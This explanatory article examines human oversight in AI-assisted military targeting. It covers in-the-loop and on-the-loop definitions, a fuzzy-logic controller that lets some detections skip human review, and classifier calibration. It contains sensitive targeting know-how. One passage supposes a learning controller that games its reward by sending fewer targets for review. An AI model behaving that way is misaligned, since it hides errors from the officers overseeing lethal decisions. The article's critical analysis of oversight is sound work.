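# Levels of human oversight in AI-assisted military targeting: in the loop, on the loop and minimal involvement

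## Targeting cycles and the levels of human oversight

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, ranking the targets and matching each one with a suitable response. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders traditionally did all of it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as identifying vehicles in satellite images, merging reports from many sensors, proposing a weapon for each target and estimating what else the weapon might hit.

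AI targeting software can flag targets faster than people can check them. A tiered oversight scheme therefore allocates limited human attention by specifying which machine outputs a person must check before the process continues, which a person only monitors, and which pass unchecked until someone decides on the attack itself. Review means a person's inspection of a machine output at an intermediate step, before the target advances to the next step. Authorisation means a responsible person's final decision that forces may attack the target. A process can include authorisation without any review, and much of the argument over "keeping a human in the loop" concerns such processes.

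### One vehicle through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target to assessing the strike. For targets that appear at short notice, a since-revised manual from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) prescribes six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. American officers also call this sequence the kill chain. It might begin when a satellite photographs an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood.

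Finding the vehicle means noticing it. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, can search the image within seconds, draw a box around the vehicle, label it a tank and attach a confidence score, usually a number from 0 to 1. An analyst may then review the result by looking at the same patch of image and agreeing or disagreeing. The Joint Chiefs call the detection an emerging target because nobody yet knows what it is. It may be a target already on the plan, a new one that needs quick handling or one that can wait for the planners. If it is not a target, the staff discard it or enter it on the no-strike list.

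Fixing the vehicle means establishing exactly what and where it is. Staff point further sensors at it, and software can merge the results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include in this step positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the vehicle will stay open to attack. Tracking then keeps it in view. Software does this without tiring, but if the track breaks, the staff will probably have to fix the vehicle again and may have to find it again.

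Most of the decisions fall in the step called "target". Staff check that the vehicle fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire). They choose a weapon, make sure the shot will not endanger friendly aircraft or troops, and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff from the US Army War College, divides this step into three parts. It treats pairing the target with a weapon as an optimisation problem that AI can solve very quickly. Clearing the shot means predicting unintended damage, which software could also do if it had live data on the positions of friendly forces. The proposal reserves validation and authorisation for people, so a targeting officer, or another leader in the cell that directs artillery and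 other fires, decides whether to attack.

Engaging means passing the order to a crew or battery, which must receive and understand it before carrying out the strike. Identification continues until then because the situation may change. In the assess step, sensors observe the strike location again. AI can help estimate the damage, and a commander may permit a second attack after a confirmed miss.

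The US Army tried out a chain of this kind at Project Convergence 2020, a demonstration of new military technology. In *The End of the Loop*, the Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) recounts how three systems together covered much of the cycle. A ground station named TITAN compiled data from various sources, a program named Prometheus recognised threats in the data and generated coordinates, and a program named FIRESTORM paired the targets with weapons.

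Each step starts from the result of the previous one. Tracking begins with a positively identified target, and the choice of weapon begins with a target that staff have already identified, located and ranked. If the box in the satellite image surrounds a piece of farm machinery and nobody notices during the find or fix steps, staff will go on to choose a suitable weapon and a clear flight path for attacking it.

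### Planned targets and sudden ones

The time staff have for all this depends on when they learn of the target. In deliberate targeting, they anticipate targets and assign weapons to them before the operation, 24 to 96 hours ahead according to Lowrance and colleagues. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes a planning period of 72 to 96 hours for each day's flying, so about five daily orders are in progress at once: one under assessment, one in execution and three at various stages of preparation.

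Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody planned for, or that appear or change during the operation. It may have to finish within minutes. The US Air Force says the steps are the same in substance as in deliberate targeting and differ only in their timing, and it advises commanders to save time by performing them simultaneously. Planned targets also go through find, fix and the remaining steps on the day of the attack, but by then the staff are mostly confirming earlier decisions.

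Planned and dynamic targeting differ in when approval is given. The joint commander approves a planned air mission beforehand, and the authority to engage then normally passes to the crew that flies it. For a dynamic target, someone must approve the engagement while the operation is running.

The vehicle at the edge of the wood could start as a planned target and become a sudden one by driving away. Lowrance and colleagues at the War College expect this to happen often in a war between large armies, where many targets are mobile and the enemy hides them. In counter-insurgency campaigns, US staffs sometimes spent weeks or months developing a single target. In a large war, Lowrance and colleagues foresee thousands of targets a day, many of them an immediate threat, and expect more and more of the work to shift from the deliberate process to the dynamic one. This is their main reason for wanting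 fewer reviews.

### Software that recommends and weapons that act

The software in the story of the vehicle is a decision-support system, which recommends targets or actions to people but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Such systems need not contain AI, and some definitions include landmines.

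*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two technologies by their place in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons operate only during mission execution, while decision-support systems can contribute at nearly every stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. The users of an autonomous weapon decide in advance on a general type of target, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. The user of a decision-support system decides about a particular object, such as a vehicle, at the time, based on what the software displays.

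In an autonomous weapon, a false positive, something wrongly flagged as a target, leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that in a decision-support system, a false positive causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The human check is therefore the main safeguard, and it fails mainly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

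A false negative is a real target that the software misses. Lowrance and colleagues consider it worse than a false positive, which is understandable for officers who expect a missed vehicle to shoot at them. More review of flagged items reduces false positives but not false negatives, because missed targets never reach the reviewer's list. Only analysts who search the raw images without cues from the software can find them.

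A setting can determine whether a system only advises its operator or engages targets by itself. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that policymakers may have to classify some systems by how a force uses them on a given occasion.

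### What the levels mean, and what they measure

Four levels of oversight recur in the debate. A human is in the loop if a person must approve a given step before the process can continue. A human is on the loop if the machine proceeds by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. Under minimal involvement, a person gives the final authorisation, but the machine carries out every other step without review. Humans are out of the loop if no one approves individual engagements or can stop them.

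| Arrangement | Outputs before the final decision | The engagement itself | How a person can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop at every step | A person approves each one | A person authorises it | By withholding approval at any step |
| Minimal involvement | They pass without review | A person authorises it | By withholding the one authorisation |
| On the loop | They pass unless a person steps in | It goes ahead by default | By stopping it in time |
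| Out of the loop | They pass without review | It goes ahead | Not at all |

Minimal involvement is the lightest of the three levels of human oversight that Lowrance and colleagues propose. At this level, the classifier detects the armoured vehicle and software tracks it. An optimisation program selects a howitzer battery, and another program estimates the danger to civilians and friendly troops. Nobody inspects any of these results. A targeting officer then reviews the assembled information and the machine's recommendations, and orders or refuses the fire mission.

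The officer's strike has a human in the loop by the definition in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), because the weapon delivers force only on a human command. Lowrance and colleagues agree, since they hold that the last step guarantees at least one human in the loop on every mission. But the strike does not meet the definition in Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card from a project with the British defence laboratory Dstl, which requires human input at every stage.

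Both sides have the facts right, but they are measuring different things. Human involvement can be measured by who initiates an action, who must approve an engagement, or how many of the machine's intermediate outputs a person has reviewed by then. In the vehicle's case, the machine initiated everything, and a person approved the engagement without having reviewed any intermediate outputs. *Principles into Practice* uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, which shows nearly the reverse pattern. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and works out how to intercept it. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop means the decision to launch or the final approach.

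Some scholars have separated some of these measurements, but not all. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) sorts US weapons policy by who engages the target and who can intervene. A person does both when a human is in the loop, while the system engages and a person can intervene when a human is on the loop. The paper's table has no column for the review of earlier outputs, so the officer who checked everything and the officer who checked nothing would be in the same row.

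Lowrance and colleagues describe the officer's final authorisation as a failsafe. When no one reviews the earlier steps, it is also the only human check on the detection, the location, the choice of weapon and the estimate of harm, and the officer receives all four from the machines that produced them. The War College paper presents a design and leaves experiments to future work, so it offers no evidence on how many errors the officer would catch.

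### How the vocabulary developed

Engineers used the term "the loop" long before the debate over autonomous weapons. DiNapoli traces it to a 1965 study for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Many military writers now equate the loop with the fighter pilot John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, although the engineering term predates Boyd's cycle.

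A division into three categories became common for robotic weapons. The US Air Force had already written that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions, rather than "in the loop", when Human Rights Watch defined the three categories in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with humans out of the loop can do so without human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was formally on the loop but supervised so little that the weapon was in effect out of the loop.

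The example behind this worry was C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quoted the robotics writer Peter Singer as saying that the operator has half a second to overrule the machine and that few operators care to try. Firlej and Taeihagh later described the problem more generally. They imagined one weapon that nobody can override after launch and another that is identical except that its operator has a very short time to veto, and asked whether a human really controls the second.

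Days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which used different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) equated the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" with a weapon that has a human on the loop. The terms do not match exactly, because the directive's "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised weapons and those with nobody on the loop.

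These definitions were written for weapons, and they do little to distinguish levels of oversight when the machine only makes recommendations. A decision-support system cannot fire, so every strike it supports begins with a human command and satisfies the 2012 definition of "in the loop". The label therefore applies whether staff review every output or none.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose redefining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role in a decision process. They discuss AI in general, with European law as background, but also aim to sharpen the older definitions from the weapons debate. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default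 and the person can prevent, change or override them. They call this involvement corrective and compare the person to a switch.

The test clearly classifies cases that the spatial picture leaves vague. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine, and a period for a veto is a switch even if the operator watches attentively. Baum and Laux note that a well-known scale of automation from 2000 treats these as neighbouring grades. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects in time. On their account, the person's role changes in kind between those levels. If the operator falls asleep, nothing happens at level 5, but the system carries on at level 6.

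They also divide corrective involvement by timing. A person may intervene while the system runs, inspect its record later and adjust its future behaviour, or set limits beforehand and revise them with experience. In targeting, these roles can fall to an operator, an analyst and a commander, of whom only the operator can save the particular vehicle, by halting the engagement. The analyst searches old images for missed targets and adds them to the training data, and the commander decides before a mission how much risk to accept.

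Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for a corrective role, held by someone prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene. Under minimal involvement, a person who must click "approve" each time, and does so without real judgement, is part of the process and does not oversee it. By this test, the targeting officer is a step in the process rather than its overseer. A scheme can therefore truthfully be described as having a human in the loop even if nobody oversees the steps leading to the officer's decision. Baum and Laux allow that one person may hold both roles, but they warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it.

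### Whether to keep the term

In a July 2026 article, DiNapoli argues that the Defense Department should stop using the loop to evaluate AI, and he gives four reasons.

It is hard to say whether a person is in the loop. The US Air Force, for example, is developing uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside a piloted fighter, whose pilot "calls plays" for them. Calling a play might put the pilot in the loop, on it or outside it, depending on which decision is meant. More general-purpose AI will blur these boundaries further.

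The term also sets no standard for what the person does. DiNapoli cites a list of nine roles for humans in the loop, compiled by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The roles range from correcting errors to being a "warm body" who preserves a human job, and a person in any of them counts as a human in the loop. US diplomats made a similar point about control at United Nations talks, in a passage that Firlej and Taeihagh reproduce. They said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgement.

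Third, he argues that focusing on the operator hides earlier choices by designers and trainers. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. No AI was involved, so the case supports a point about blame in automated systems generally. Finally, DiNapoli objects that the metaphor puts the machine at the centre and places people in relation to it, when war is a human activity in which machines are tools.

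There is a reasonable case for keeping the loop terms. DiNapoli grants that loops may describe single, well-defined decision cycles, and a targeting process with named steps is close to a series of such cycles. Crootof and her co-authors, whose criticisms he relies on, keep the term. Baum and Laux concede that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process is meant. A driver may have to confirm each lane change while the car chooses the route by itself, and so be in one loop and on another. They therefore require the speaker to name the process, which largely meets the complaint about location. For example, "A person must approve the identification, and a different person must authorise the strike" can be checked, and it still uses the idea of a gate.

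The complaint about quality is stronger, because describing a person's position cannot show whether that person has the time, information and authority to judge. Baum and Laux accept this and treat position as necessary but usually not sufficient. DiNapoli proposes "meaningful human control" instead, which he says exists, in general, if a human keeps the ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes. States have never agreed on a definition of the phrase, and his version is also a matter of degree. The officer at the end of the unreviewed chain can shape the outcome by refusing to fire. How well that officer understands the outcome depends on what the screen shows besides a box, a score and a recommended weapon.

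## How a controller decides how much review each target gets

Lowrance and colleagues presented a scheme at a 2022 conference in Orlando in which a small program called a fuzzy-logic controller determines which targets reach the authorising officer unreviewed. For each target the software detects, the controller uses two numbers, the classifier's confidence in the detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, to assign maximum, moderate or minimum human involvement.

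Lowrance and colleagues want the amount of review to vary with the circumstances, because re-inspecting every detection would create a backlog when satellites scan a large area in seconds. They compare their scheme to driver-assistance systems in cars, where the driver supervises and takes over when the system's confidence drops. In targeting, a target with a low-confidence output would not move to the next step until a person had verified that output. In Baum and Laux's terms, the controller decides for each target which steps have a gate.

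### The three workflows

Under maximum involvement, people lead every step. AI may help, but a person must verify each output before the targeting process continues. For the armoured vehicle at the edge of the wood, an analyst would confirm the detection and track, a planner would confirm the choice of howitzer battery, and someone would check the estimate of danger to civilians and friendly troops.

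Minimum involvement, the paper's name for minimal involvement, removes all of these checks.

Moderate involvement adds two conditional checks to minimum involvement. The classifier's confidence must be above a stringent threshold, and the software's estimate of the risk of unintended damage must be below one. If either check fails, a person must inspect the output. The 2022 paper gives no figures for the thresholds. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), a monograph that restates the scheme for Army readers, gives an example in which the commander requires confidence above 95% and a likelihood of unintended consequences below 5%. A vehicle identified with 97% confidence and an estimated 2% chance of unintended harm would then go through unreviewed. If the estimated chance of harm were 8%, a person would have to inspect the output. The choice of weapon has no threshold, so under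 moderate involvement nobody has to check it before the officer does.

All three workflows end with the officer's authorisation. To keep this step from becoming a bottleneck too, Lowrance and colleagues propose that several officers hold the authority and that a busy cell pass some of its targets to another headquarters responsible for the same area. The officer who authorises a strike may therefore work in a different headquarters from the commander whose risk tolerance determined how much review the target received.

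### The commander's dial

The commander sets risk tolerance with a knob that runs from low to high, which Lowrance and colleagues compare to a dimmer switch. They expect a commander to choose a low setting, which calls for more human control, when supporting a counter-insurgency mission or fighting in a dense city with many civilians nearby. They expect a high setting in a battle on mostly open ground, or when friendly troops are about to be overrun and need artillery at once. The knob will probably stay in one position for some time, while the confidence score changes with every detection, so two vehicles in the same satellite image can receive different levels of review.

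Lowrance and colleagues reject the alternative of having the commander adjust the confidence threshold directly, because commanders would find it unintuitive to translate the risk they will accept into a classifier's score. They also want the system to weigh several factors together, which a single threshold cannot do.

The paper's abstract describes a controller that uses the AI's confidence at each stage of targeting, but the version worked out in the paper uses only one of these, the classifier's confidence in the detection. The paper mentions two other possible inputs, the software's choice of weapon and the estimated likelihood of harm to civilians or friendly troops, but leaves them out to keep the illustration simple. As a result, the estimate of harm doesn't affect which workflow a target enters, and it can trigger a review only if the target is already in the moderate workflow. A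 target in the minimum workflow can reach the officer even when the estimated likelihood of harm is high, because no threshold stops it.

Adding the missing inputs would make the controller harder to follow. With three categories per input, two inputs need nine rules and four need 81. Pfaff and colleagues recommend fuzzy logic partly because people can easily understand and explain its rules, which is more plausible for nine rules than for 81.

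### Nine rules and a worked example

Fuzzy logic calculates with categories that have blurred edges. A confidence score of 66 can belong partly to "moderate" and partly to "high", whereas in ordinary logic it either counts as "high" or does not. The designers use expert judgement to define these categories, called fuzzy sets. In one illustration by Lowrance and colleagues, a score of 80 belongs 85% to "high" and 15% to "moderate".

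Each of the controller's nine rules has the form "if confidence is low and risk tolerance is low, then human involvement is maximum". The paper's text gives only two others. High confidence with high tolerance gives minimum involvement, and moderate confidence with moderate tolerance gives moderate involvement. The remaining six rules in the table below are based on the assumption that the two inputs are treated symmetrically. The numbers in brackets are the values that the controller averages: 1 for maximum, 0.5 for moderate and 0 for minimum.

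| | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence** | Maximum (1) | Maximum (1) | Moderate (0.5) |
| **Moderate confidence** | Maximum (1) | Moderate (0.5) | Minimum (0) |
| **High confidence** | Moderate (0.5) | Minimum (0) | Minimum (0) |

Suppose the classifier gives the vehicle a score of 66 and the commander has set the dial to 33. These are the numbers in the paper's own example. The score belongs half to "moderate" and half to "high", and the dial setting belongs half to "low" and half to "moderate". Two categories for each input make four combinations, so four rules apply, each of them partly. To find how strongly a rule applies, the controller multiplies the two memberships, and here every product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. (A programmer could take the smaller of the two memberships instead, which would leave the result of this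 example unchanged.) The controller then multiplies each rule's strength by its value:

- moderate confidence and moderate tolerance: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125
- high confidence and moderate tolerance: 0.25 × 0 = 0
- moderate confidence and low tolerance: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- high confidence and low tolerance: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

The four strengths add up to 1, so the sum of these products, 0.5, is already the weighted average. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and a result above 0.75 means maximum. Anything in between means moderate involvement, which is what the vehicle gets.

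Now the commander turns the dial to 66. The satellite image and the score stay the same, but the dial setting belongs half to "moderate" and half to "high". Of the four rules that apply, only the one for moderate confidence and moderate tolerance has a value above zero. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the controller assigns the vehicle minimum involvement.

With the example thresholds from *Trusting AI*, this change removes a human check. In the moderate workflow, a score of 66 is far below the required 95, so an analyst must look at the image before the vehicle can advance. In the minimum workflow, nobody has to look at it until the officer decides on the strike. If the vehicle is actually farm machinery, it could reach the officer without being reviewed by an analyst who might have noticed the mistake.

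### Who sets the level

The commander's turn of the dial has this effect only because of how the designers filled in the table. If they had been more cautious and allowed minimum involvement only when both inputs are high, the four rules that apply with the dial at 66 would have the values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average would be 0.375, so the vehicle would stay in the moderate workflow, where an analyst must look at it. The designers could get the same outcome from the symmetric table by lowering the cut-off for minimum involvement from 0.25 to 0.1.

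The designers decide what each position of the dial means, and the commander chooses a position. Whether the classifier's score deserves so much weight is a separate problem. The analyst and the authorising officer, who would have to catch any mistake, have no part in setting the level of review. Lowrance and colleagues sometimes call the controller's output a recommendation and sometimes a decision, but they describe no step at which an analyst could insist on more review than the controller assigns.

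Pfaff and colleagues argue that the controller helps with accountability because it makes commanders responsible for the accuracy of their risk assessments. Holding them responsible is fair only if they know what each setting does, which they cannot learn from a dial marked from low to high. A display could show the lowest score that skips review at the current setting and how many recent detections skipped it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a more informative arrangement for an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander sees several options, each with its risks in time, exposure to the enemy and mechanical failure, then chooses one and delegates it to the machine within set limits.

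"Risk tolerance" is also ambiguous. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reproduces the US military's standard method for system safety, which rates a hazard's probability and severity separately. The dial has one scale for both, so a commander who turns it up might mean that mistakes are unlikely in this terrain, or that they would do little harm there because no civilians are nearby.

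The dial also doesn't specify who bears the risk. *Trusting AI* describes lethal targeting as a balance between defeating the enemy, sparing civilians and protecting one's own troops, and notes that reducing the risk to any one of these shifts risk onto the others. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun turns up the dial to protect them from delay, which adds risk for anyone inside a wrongly identified vehicle. The commander may be right to accept that risk, but "high risk tolerance" poorly describes a choice that makes the commander's own force safer.

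*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for AI in general, proposes setting the level of oversight by the risk that a system's decisions pose, with closer human involvement when the possible harm is graver. The War College controller instead responds to the commander's willingness to accept harm, so the same possible harm can lead to close involvement one day and very little the next.

Much depends on the rule table, but a programme could satisfy the Pentagon's rules for buying software without submitting such a table for outside approval before the software enters service. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined these rules, called the software acquisition pathway, by following an imagined targeting programme through them. The programme's manager must obey the department's general policy on responsible AI, but the pathway requires no document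 devoted to human oversight. It also has no fixed way to verify, before the execution phase begins, that the software makes meaningful oversight technically possible.

### Comparison with fixed thresholds

Fuzzy sets are meant to replace a fixed threshold with a gradual transition. A fixed threshold would be much simpler, since analysts would inspect every detection that scores below, say, 80 and let the rest through. But Lowrance and colleagues object that one number cannot suit every situation. If the threshold is too high, analysts get more detections than they can handle, and if it is too low, more false positives and misclassified targets get through. They also object that a hard cut-off treats a score of 79 quite differently from a score of 80.

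They do so only in the middle of the calculation, because the controller's output is one of three workflows and the cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75 bring back the abrupt change. The next table shows the result for three dial positions under the symmetric rules. It assumes that the dial belongs wholly to "low" at one end, wholly to "moderate" in the middle and wholly to "high" at the other end, and that a score's memberships always add up to 1.

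| Dial position | Maximum involvement | Moderate involvement | Minimum involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Scores below 66 | Scores of 66 and above | Never |
| Middle | Scores below 33 | Scores from 33 to 66 | Scores above 66 |
| Highest | Never | Scores of 33 and below | Scores above 33 |

At any given dial position, the two-input controller works like a pair of ordinary confidence thresholds. With the dial in the middle, a score of 66 leads to moderate involvement and a score of 67 to minimum involvement. When the commander turns the dial, it moves these thresholds without showing them. A graded output, such as the share of detections that analysts sample, would keep the smoothness that Lowrance and colleagues want.

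Both ends of the dial produce results a commander might not expect. At the highest setting, a detection with a score of 34 passes every intermediate step without review. The more cautious table, which allows minimum involvement only when both inputs are high, would raise that limit to 66. At the lowest setting, a vehicle with a score of 97 still enters the moderate workflow, clears the 95% threshold and, if the harm estimate is also good enough, reaches the officer with no earlier review. To guarantee full review at this setting, the designers would have to write "maximum" in all three cells of the low-tolerance column.

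Simpler automatic rules are already common in military command centres. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes dashboards on which each part of a system shows green once it meets a set standard. When every part is green, the system can act without human input, as a missile defence system may do against an incoming threat. Such rules are fast and always give the same result for the same inputs, but Scherrenburg is concerned about circumstances they do not cover. The fuzzy controller has the same limitation, because its rules are also fixed and it uses only the inputs it has. A refugee column moving towards the wood would affect the level of review only if it changed the score or if the commander heard of it and turned the dial.

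### Older scales of automation

Engineers had scales for how people and computers divide work long before anyone applied AI to targeting. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person.

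All three War College workflows require a person to approve the strike, which is roughly level 5 on the version of the scale that Baum and Laux discuss. The workflows differ in what happens before that approval, so a single scale of this kind does not separate them very well.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have its own level of automation. In the minimum workflow, software does almost all of the acquiring and analysing and also proposes the weapon, but a person decides whether to strike.

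In the model, the controller produces one result for the whole chain, so it can only add or remove reviews in bundles. A commander short of analysts might sensibly let software choose the howitzer battery but still insist that a person check every estimate of civilian harm, and none of the three workflows offers that combination. The moderate workflow comes closest, but it requires a person to check the harm estimate only when a threshold fails.

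Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. An officer who receives a finished package from software has a different job from one who has followed the target since its detection, even though both give the same authorisation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a fellow researcher that models built on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. Only observation can establish how carefully a person reviews a detection when a workflow diagram specifies that they should.

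### Adaptive automation

The War College controller uses adaptive automation, meaning that the level of automation can change during an operation, in this case from one target to the next. Human-factors researchers had studied this approach for decades before the War College proposal. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the usual reason for it, which is that the traditional practice of fixing the type and level of automation in advance has led to unexpected losses of efficiency, performance and safety.

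Researchers call the power to change the level "invocation authority". According to *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a human operator can hold it, a computer can hold it, or the two can share it, with one suggesting a change and the other approving it. Earlier research had found that who holds it affects performance, workload and the operator's awareness of the situation. Under the War College scheme, the computer holds this authority for each target, and the commander influences its decisions through the dial. Shared authority would let an analyst who notices a run of strange detections raise the level of review without first persuading the commander to turn the dial.

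Much of this research aims to help overloaded operators. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports a test of adaptive automation with eight naval officers in a realistic simulation of a command centre. The system used a hybrid trigger, which combined different kinds of signal to change the level of automation. The test found a 60% overall gain in efficiency and no negative side effects. The result is encouraging for adaptive automation in military command, but the sample was small, and greater efficiency does not necessarily mean catching more mistakes.

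The naval work was meant to reduce the officers' mental workload. Lowrance and colleagues also start from the problem of overloaded analysts, but none of the four inputs they suggest measures how busy the analysts are. At a given dial setting, the controller will let some detections skip human review even when analysts are idle, and will send others for review even when analysts can't keep up. The commander can compensate by turning the dial, but its setting then reflects staffing as well as risk. An input for queue length would be easy to add and would let the controller send more detections for review when analysts have time.

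### Tests and extensions

Pfaff and colleagues, like Lowrance and colleagues before them, report no experiment with the controller, and no later test of it seems to have been published. Their monograph draws on two years of observing Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tried out AI for targeting. But the corps was then using AI mainly to detect targets, so the exercises give no evidence about a program that assigns levels of review.

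The monograph's claim that the controller counteracts automation bias is hard to accept without a test. Pfaff and colleagues reason that the scheme lets people know when a detection is uncertain. An analyst who receives a detection because of its low score does learn this. The officer at the end of the minimum workflow learns much less, because either a high score or a high dial setting could have put the target in that workflow. Unless the screen shows both numbers, the officer could easily assume that the target skipped earlier review because it had a high score.

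The 2022 paper suggests studying whether an adjustable dial makes people trust the system more. It would be more useful to count how many wrong targets reach the officer at each level and how many of those the officer rejects. Researchers could do this with old images in which they already know what each object was.

Lowrance and colleagues also suggest replacing the fixed rules with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. These would depend on whether a human had to correct the program's past decisions. But people can correct only what they have inspected, so a false positive that nobody reviewed and the officer approved would count as a success. The program could learn to avoid penalties by sending fewer targets for review. To prevent this, analysts would have to check a random sample of the detections that had gone through unreviewed.

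*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) offers a different extension, a simulation model in which the machine's autonomy changes with the needs of the mission and the preferences of its human partner. Joint decisions in the model depend on the human's confidence as well as the machine's. In the War College controller, by contrast, an analyst's doubts about a detection do not affect the level of review. The model performed well on proportionality assessment, the legal weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage, but the simulation does not show how real staff would behave under such a system.

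Some experimental evidence supports keeping the last step human. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) found that pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release and a computer located and identified targets than they did under full automation. This suggests that keeping the final decision helps pilots stay alert, but it does not show that they would notice when the computer had identified the wrong object.

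Evidence from recent wars weakens the case for relying on the last step. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, found that soldiers often misidentified targets even when no AI was involved. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, 17% of US casualties came from friendly fire. CNA concluded that requiring a human decision at the trigger would not eliminate the risk to civilians. Forces in Afghanistan had more success from 2009 by moving some critical tasks to earlier stages of targeting, so that operators had fewer decisions to make under pressure. The minimum workflow instead removes the earlier human checks.

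## When a confidence score can decide whether a person looks

When the War College controller's dial is in the middle, a vehicle that scores above 66 can reach the authorising officer before anyone has looked at the image. This is safe only if a high score means the identification is likely to be correct. A neural network does not guarantee this, and its scores often become a less reliable guide to accuracy when the weather, terrain or sensor differs from those in the training images.

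### From image to score

The last layer of a classifier produces a number, called a logit, for each label it knows. A larger logit favours that label, but logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

score for label k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit for label k, and K is the number of labels. The highest result is the confidence score. Suppose the vehicle at the edge of the wood gets logits of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tractor". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their total, 64.7, gives results of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence score is about 0.84, for "tank".

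Lowrance and colleagues interpret such a score as the probability that the target type is present in the image, although they mention that engineers can scale it to resemble the chance of a correct label. Without that scaling, the interpretation is unsafe because softmax only compares the labels with one another. If the picture showed a haystack, softmax would still divide a total of 1 among tank, truck and tractor, and "tank" might get most of it. The formula also doesn't account for how often earlier scores of 0.84 were right.

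### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is the match between confidence scores and how often the outputs are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a simple illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds for every score p between 0 and 1:

P(label is correct | score = p) = p

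The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort predictions into bins by score and find the gap between the average score and the share of correct labels in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Take 1,000 detections. In one bin, 600 have an average score of 0.95 and 540 are right, so the gap is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. In the other, 400 have an average score of 0.70 and 240 are right, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

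A low ECE does not make a score useful for choosing what to review. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could attach its overall success rate to every image. If it were right 80% of the time and always gave a score of 0.8, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help an analyst find the 20% of detections that were wrong. The ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, and it is sensitive to small test sets (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*).

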